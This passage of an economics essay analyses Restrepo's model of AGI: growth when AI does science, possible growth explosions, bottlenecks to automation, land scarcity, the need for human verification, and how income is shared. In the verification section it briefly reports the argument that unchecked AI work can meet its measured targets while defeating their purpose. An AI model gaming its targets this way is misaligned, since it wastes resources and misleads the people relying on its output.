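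Without AI, the number of scientists limits scientific work, so technology can't keep growing in the long run unless the population does. Restrepo now assumes that AGI can do scientific work too, that all of it is a bottleneck, and that compute grows at a constant rate, g_Q. A fixed fraction of compute, λ, goes to science. By the same reasoning as in Proposition 1, computers are eventually used in every scientific task. By Proposition 9, output is again a sum of compute and labor, now multiplied by Z, which depends on compute instead of population.

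The growth rates in Proposition 10 follow from the idea equation. Technology can grow steadily only if Z^β grows as fast as scientific work, which in the long run grows as fast as compute. So Z grows at g_Q/β. Output is proportional to Z times compute, which gives:

g_Y = g_Q·(1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 20% a year and β = 2, technology grows by 10% a year and output by 30%. Output would grow by 20% if all compute were used for production, and by only 10% if it were all used for science.

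Wages now grow too, though Restrepo doesn't state this explicitly. A production worker still saves a fixed amount of compute, but each unit of compute produces more as technology improves. In the example, production wages grow by 10% a year. Labor's share still goes to zero because output grows three times as fast. The flat wages in the earlier propositions apply only when Z is constant.

### How much compute should go to science?

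The share of compute that goes to science, λ, affects the long-run level of output but not its growth rate, which is the same at 1% as at 99%. Long-run output is proportional to λ^(1/β)·(1 − λ), where the first factor reflects better technology and the second reflects the compute left for production. Output is highest when λ = 1/(1 + β), which is one third if β = 2.

A third is too much if people care more about the present than the future, because science pays off later. Proposition 11 gives the best long-run share:

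λ* = g_Q / (βρ + (1 + β)·γ·g_Q)

Here ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ = 2% and γ = 1, the example gives 0.2/0.64, or about 31%. With γ = 2 it gives 16%, because people in the future will be rich and need the extra output less. An economy that starts with little scientific knowledge relative to its compute should begin above the long-run share and fall to it.

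### Does growth explode?

Restrepo concludes that AI in science need not lead to explosive growth, because "this requires an exploding amount of compute". That is correct within his model, but the model fixes the growth of compute in advance, so nobody can use extra output to build data centers faster.

A variation on the model, which is not in Restrepo's paper, shows how much depends on this. Suppose a fixed share of output buys compute at a constant price. When compute is large enough for the workers' contribution to be negligible, output is proportional to Z·Q, so:

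growth rate of Q = a·Z

growth rate of Z = b·Q·Z^(−β)

The constants a and b depend on the shares of output and compute that go to each use. Dividing the change in Z by the change in Q gives (b/a)·Z^(−β), so Z^(β+1) eventually grows in proportion to Q. The growth rate of Q is therefore proportional to Q^(1/(1+β)). More compute makes compute grow faster, so the solution to the equations reaches infinity in finite time.

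With β = 2, every eightfold increase in compute doubles its growth rate. If compute starts out growing by 20% a year (compounded continuously), the path looks like this:

| Years | Growth rate of compute | Compute | Compute if growth stayed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 40% | 8 | 4.5 |
| 11.25 | 80% | 64 | 9.5 |
| 13.1 | 160% | 512 | 13.8 |
| 15 | no limit | no limit | 20 |

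Making ideas harder to find only postpones the explosion. The time until it happens is (1 + β) divided by the initial growth rate. With β = 3.1, the value that Korinek and colleagues use for the difficulty of finding ideas, it takes about 20 years instead of 15. The explosion needs both loops, because without science Z would be constant and compute would only grow exponentially.

This model economy reaches infinity only if nothing else is scarce. Suppose that a unit of compute becomes more expensive as the stock grows, with its price proportional to Q^θ. The growth rate of compute is then proportional to Q^((1−θβ)/(1+β)), and growth accelerates only if θ is below 1/β. For β = 2, the explosion disappears if quadrupling the stock of compute at least doubles the price of adding to it. So the "no explosion" result depends on how steeply the cost of compute rises, which Restrepo doesn't model.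 Thompson and colleagues make the related argument that future models should explain the production of compute because it will shape the pace of the transition.

Published models that let capital or effective compute respond give different results depending on which feedback loops they include. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, capital does respond and research receives a share of a growing GDP, but even in the extreme case AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back, the horizon is short, and new ideas don't improve AI. The model therefore cannot produce the singularities of Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) or the research-driven explosion of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), and Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects a likely lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the website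 for exploring the scenarios, describes the extreme case as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". In the model, that self-improvement is part of the assumed path of AI productivity, not a result.

An intelligence explosion may not need more hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed and lets AI improve its own software. Progress can still diverge in finite time, but only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the research it gets from each unit of compute both grow fast enough. If only the share of tasks grows, the fixed compute has to cover more and more tasks, and if only research per unit of compute grows, the tasks left to people limit progress.

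Tadepalli estimates a return to research of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, which occurs in 49% of simulations. Restrepo's assumptions rule out this route too, because his compute requirements settle at final values and better technology raises the output of production but not of science. Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for their experiments could still prevent the explosion.

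## Which results survive when the assumptions change

### A bottleneck that computers never learn

Suppose that computers can never do repairs, so α₂ in the two-task economy is infinite instead of 4. All compute goes into energy, and output is √(1 + Q). The repairer earns exactly half of output, however large Q becomes. Labor therefore receives at least half of all income, total wages grow without limit, and none of Propositions 1 to 5 holds.

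Only one of the two workers gains. When Q = 9,999, the repairer earns 50 and the energy worker 0.005, compared with 0.25 under full AGI. (If the energy worker could retrain, both would do repairs and earn about 35.)

Labor keeps half because the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1 in this economy. The table shows the results for other values of σ, using the constant-elasticity formula with weights of one half, so each economy starts with an output of 1 and two wages of 0.5.

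| σ | Compute (Q) | Output | Energy worker's wage | Repairer's wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 9,999 | 2.00 | under 0.0001 | 2.00 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 100 | 0.005 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 99 | 30.25 | 0.275 | 2.75 | 10% |
| 2 | 9,999 | 2,550 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 1% |

When σ is 0.5, extra energy can't make up for missing repairs. Output levels off just below 2, and almost all of it goes to the repairer. When σ is 2, output eventually grows as fast as compute and labor's share goes to zero, as in Propositions 3 and 5, but the repairer's wage still grows without limit. In this family of economies, labor gets both growing wages and a lasting share of income only when σ = 1.

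Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, applies the idea to physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, take far more computing power than mathematics or logic, which people find hard. Bara says he is relaxing an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, and finds that labor can keep a constant share of income. But Restrepo already lets the cost differ from task to task. Bara gets a permanent labor share by making the requirement infinite for some physical bottlenecks, which drops Premise 1, or by capping compute, which drops Premise 2. (Any cap leaves labor something. With the original requirements and Q stuck at 95, labor would keep 5% of income forever.)

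In Bara's numerical example, physical work requires ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by 22% a year. Computers finish taking over cognitive work after 11.5 years and start on physical work after about 92, so even a gap this large delays the automation of physical work by only about 80 years. Bara puts labor's share at zero by year 100, which is too soon. By Restrepo's formula, it would still be 17% then and would reach 1% around year 115.

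### Work that people want a person to do

Work that people value because of who does it is a better candidate for an infinite compute requirement than physical work, which may only be difficult to automate. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle and achievement are much of what spectators pay for. Benzell suggests the pidyon haben, a Jewish ceremony in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Fradkin can easily imagine a virtual kohen, but Benzell replies that a human rabbi decides whether the payment counts. The economist Alex Imas, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, calls all such goods and services the "relational sector" and expects them to stay scarce because the supply of people is limited.

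For care work, Restrepo relies on his example of a superhuman therapist and adds a medical one, asking whether anyone would keep sick children from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". This argument is persuasive where people mainly want the result, but it doesn't work for sport, because a machine that outruns every sprinter is no substitute for a race between people.

Restrepo addresses arts and sports separately, on the last slide of his conference talk. He argues that human performers have to compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that it is hard to think of something with cultural value as a bottleneck. He thinks stars' pay reflects how each culture distributes consumption and status, and remarks that the American football player Tom Brady would be poor if he were Colombian. Even if everyone found some art infinitely valuable, only a few people would earn growing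 wages from it.

If Restrepo is right that sport isn't a bottleneck, his main results hold even if computers can't do it. In the economy with energy and music, the musician's wage levels off below 2 whether replacing the musician takes 4 units of compute or infinitely many. His point about the select few is a weaker defense of Proposition 5, because labor's share depends on workers' total pay, however many people receive it. That total depends on how much people spend on human work as they get richer. If they always spent 10% of income on it, labor's share could never fall below 10%.

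Thompson and colleagues add that as incomes rise, people devote a larger fraction of their spending to healthcare, entertainment and education. Restrepo's production function rules this out because it covers consumers' preferences as well as technology, and constant returns to scale mean that people who are twice as rich want twice as much of everything. If people did most of the work in those sectors, labor's share would fall more slowly than he predicts. Benzell expects labor's share to drop from about 60% to between 5% and 20% within a century of AGI, and gives less than a 10% chance that it falls below 1%.

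Thompson and colleagues also argue that Restrepo assumes more than he needs. They would define AGI as the point at which computers can do some set of tasks that is enough by itself for output to grow without limit. Athletes could then stay irreplaceable without limiting growth. But this definition is too weak to preserve the results about income. The economy with human-only repairs and σ = 1 meets it, because energy alone lets output grow without limit, yet labor keeps half of income. The definition would also have to require that the value of the remaining human work levels off, as it does in the discussants' own example, where every task is supplementary.

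### Checking what AI has done

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose human verification as a different lasting bottleneck. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as compute and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, firms find it profitable to deploy AI whose work nobody has checked. Some of that work meets its measured targets but defeats their purpose, so it uses up resources and adds to GDP without doing much good. They argue, against Restrepo's title, that people "will indeed be missed", because someone has to set goals, check results and accept liability for failures.

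Restrepo's model counts a unit of work by a computer the same as a unit by a person, so it doesn't account for bad work. But verification is valuable work and therefore already on his list of tasks, so the dispute is about whether a finite amount of compute can do it. Catalini and colleagues say that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both can have the same blind spots. Reliable checking could therefore take a lot of compute, but that doesn't show that no amount would be enough. They also expect better monitoring tools to let each expert check more.

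Their argument is stronger for the transition. Junior employees become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the future supply of people who can check AI. Restrepo holds the number of people with each skill constant, so his model leaves out this problem.

### When land or energy is scarce

Proposition 6 is that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, when people did all the work without compute. To prove it, Restrepo imagines sending a small representative group, say 1% of the workers with each skill, to a "no-AGI zone" where they work as people used to. With constant returns to scale, they would produce 1% of the old output, all of which went to wages. The rest of the economy would lose what they contribute now, which is 1% of current total wages. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the move cannot raise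 total output. Current total wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones. In the two-task economy with plentiful compute, they are 1.25, compared with 1 before AGI.

Benzell and Fradkin take this to mean that people could always break away and rebuild their own economy, which Fradkin calls "a ridiculous argument". The proof doesn't require anyone to leave, but the zone does need inputs. Benzell compares the argument to saying that anyone can take wood from the forest to make a knife, and points out that a powerful AI might need the wood first. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if anything other than compute and human skill is scarce, because the zone would have to compete for it.

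A small economy with land shows how. Let output be:

Y = √((Q + L)·T)

There is one worker (L = 1) and one unit of land (T = 1), and one unit of compute does the work of one person.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Wage | Land rent | Wage plus rent | Income from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 99 | 10 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.95 |

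The wage halves by Q = 3 and then keeps falling toward zero. Moving to a no-AGI zone wouldn't help, because the worker would have to rent land at the new price and would again earn 0.25. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers the possibility that wages fall too low to live on.

Land is now a bottleneck, as the repairer was when computers could not do repairs. Compute can't produce land, so output grows only about half as fast as compute, and half of all income goes to landowners. Labor's share of income still goes to zero.

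Wages and rent together rise from 1 to 1.25, as Restrepo predicts in a footnote. He argues that AGI therefore can't make "us" collectively worse off, since we own the land as well as our labor. But a worker who owns no land loses half their income, while one who owns the land gains 25%.

Restrepo also replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. In this example, land would have to grow as fast as compute and labor combined to keep the wage at 0.5, so a modest expansion isn't enough. Thompson and colleagues likewise note that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor, and they mention rare earth minerals as a possible limit.

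The example exaggerates how quickly this would happen. In a post on wages under full automation, the economist Philip Trammell observes that natural resources receive only a small share of income today, so constant returns are a reasonable approximation near current conditions. If land received 5% of income instead of half, compute would have to do the work of about a million times the human workforce before wages halved. But Restrepo's long-run figures for compute are far larger than that, and land's share could rise as compute grows.

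Wages can also fall when no natural resource is scarce. Benzell worries that nobody will invest in making people productive if investing in AI pays better, and Trammell has a model in which this happens. In a simple version, a worker with k units of capital produces √k. Before AI, the economy has one unit of capital and the worker earns 0.5. AI then lets each unit of capital produce 1 unit of output without a worker. Owners now leave capital with the worker only as long as each additional unit adds at least 1 unit of output, so k and the wage both fall to 0.25, however much capital the economy has. Proposition 6 doesn't cover this case because Restrepo's economy before AGI has no capital that could move from workers to AI.

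### Reserving land and energy for people

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues, like Restrepo, that people can keep jobs that AI does better because compute has more valuable uses. But this protects them only if something limits AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips meets that condition, but a shortage of land or energy does not, because people need those too. Horses lost their jobs to motor vehicles, he says, largely because city land and human care had become more valuable in other uses. He therefore favors some limit on the land and energy that data centers can use.

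In the economy with land, reserving half of the land for human use would hold the wage at about 0.35 no matter how much compute was added. This would reduce output by only 3% at Q = 3, but by 23% at Q = 99. By then it would be much cheaper to let computers use the land and pay the worker out of the proceeds.

Smith is also more optimistic than Restrepo about pay. He expects the value of AI's other uses to rise without limit as society gets richer, which would let wages keep rising too. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, and wages settle with it.

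A shortage of land might also stop the growth of compute. Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), points out that people keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. In the economy with land, the return on a unit of compute falls from 0.5 toward zero. If investors needed a return of 0.25, they would stop adding compute at Q = 3, and labor would keep 12.5% of income. In the two-task economy with full AGI, the return never falls below 0.25, so the same investors could keep adding compute forever.

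### Who receives the income

Workers can live well in an economy where labor's share is close to zero if they own some of the compute. In the two-task economy with Q = 95, wages total 1.25 and income from compute totals 23.75. Owning 5% of the compute would almost double the workers' income. If they owned none, the energy worker would have to live on half the pre-AGI wage. Restrepo does not model how ownership is distributed.

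Fradkin draws the same distinction between labor losing its value and people becoming poorer. He says that if people control the AI and own what it produces, they can stop working and still have all the goods. Despite their objections, both hosts think average real wages will probably be higher a century after AGI than they are today. Benzell puts the chance at about 70% and Fradkin at 80%.

Thompson and colleagues are less confident that workers will benefit, partly because today's economy is already partly automated, whereas Proposition 6 compares AGI with an economy that has no compute. Workers today therefore have more to lose. In the example economy where the technique for repairs arrives late, automating repairs cuts total wages from 2.60 to 1.25, which is still above the original 1. The discussants also cite research by David Autor and Thompson, which finds that wages have tended to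 fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job.

They also warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Restrepo assumes throughout that markets pay workers what they add to output, and this might then stop being true. Workers would need redistribution more, but the owners would have the most to lose from it and would be best placed to block it.

Restrepo briefly suggests two ways to share the gains. One is to redistribute them through a universal income. With Q = 95, a 10% tax on income from compute would raise about 2.4, nearly twice what both workers earn. The other is to treat compute as a public resource, like land or natural capital, and distribute its returns broadly. The comparison with land is imperfect because compute has to be built. Restrepo's model takes the growth of compute as given, so neither policy can discourage investment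 in the model.

Albrecht argues in Economic Forces that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as labor still matters, because less investment means lower wages. In the two-task economy, this is true until Q = 3. After that, total wages no longer depend on compute, so a tax that slowed investment would not change wages but would shrink the income available to share. A tax on land rent avoids this problem because nobody can respond by supplying less land. In the economy with land, rent has risen by 0.5 by Q = 3, and half of that increase would cover the worker's entire loss.
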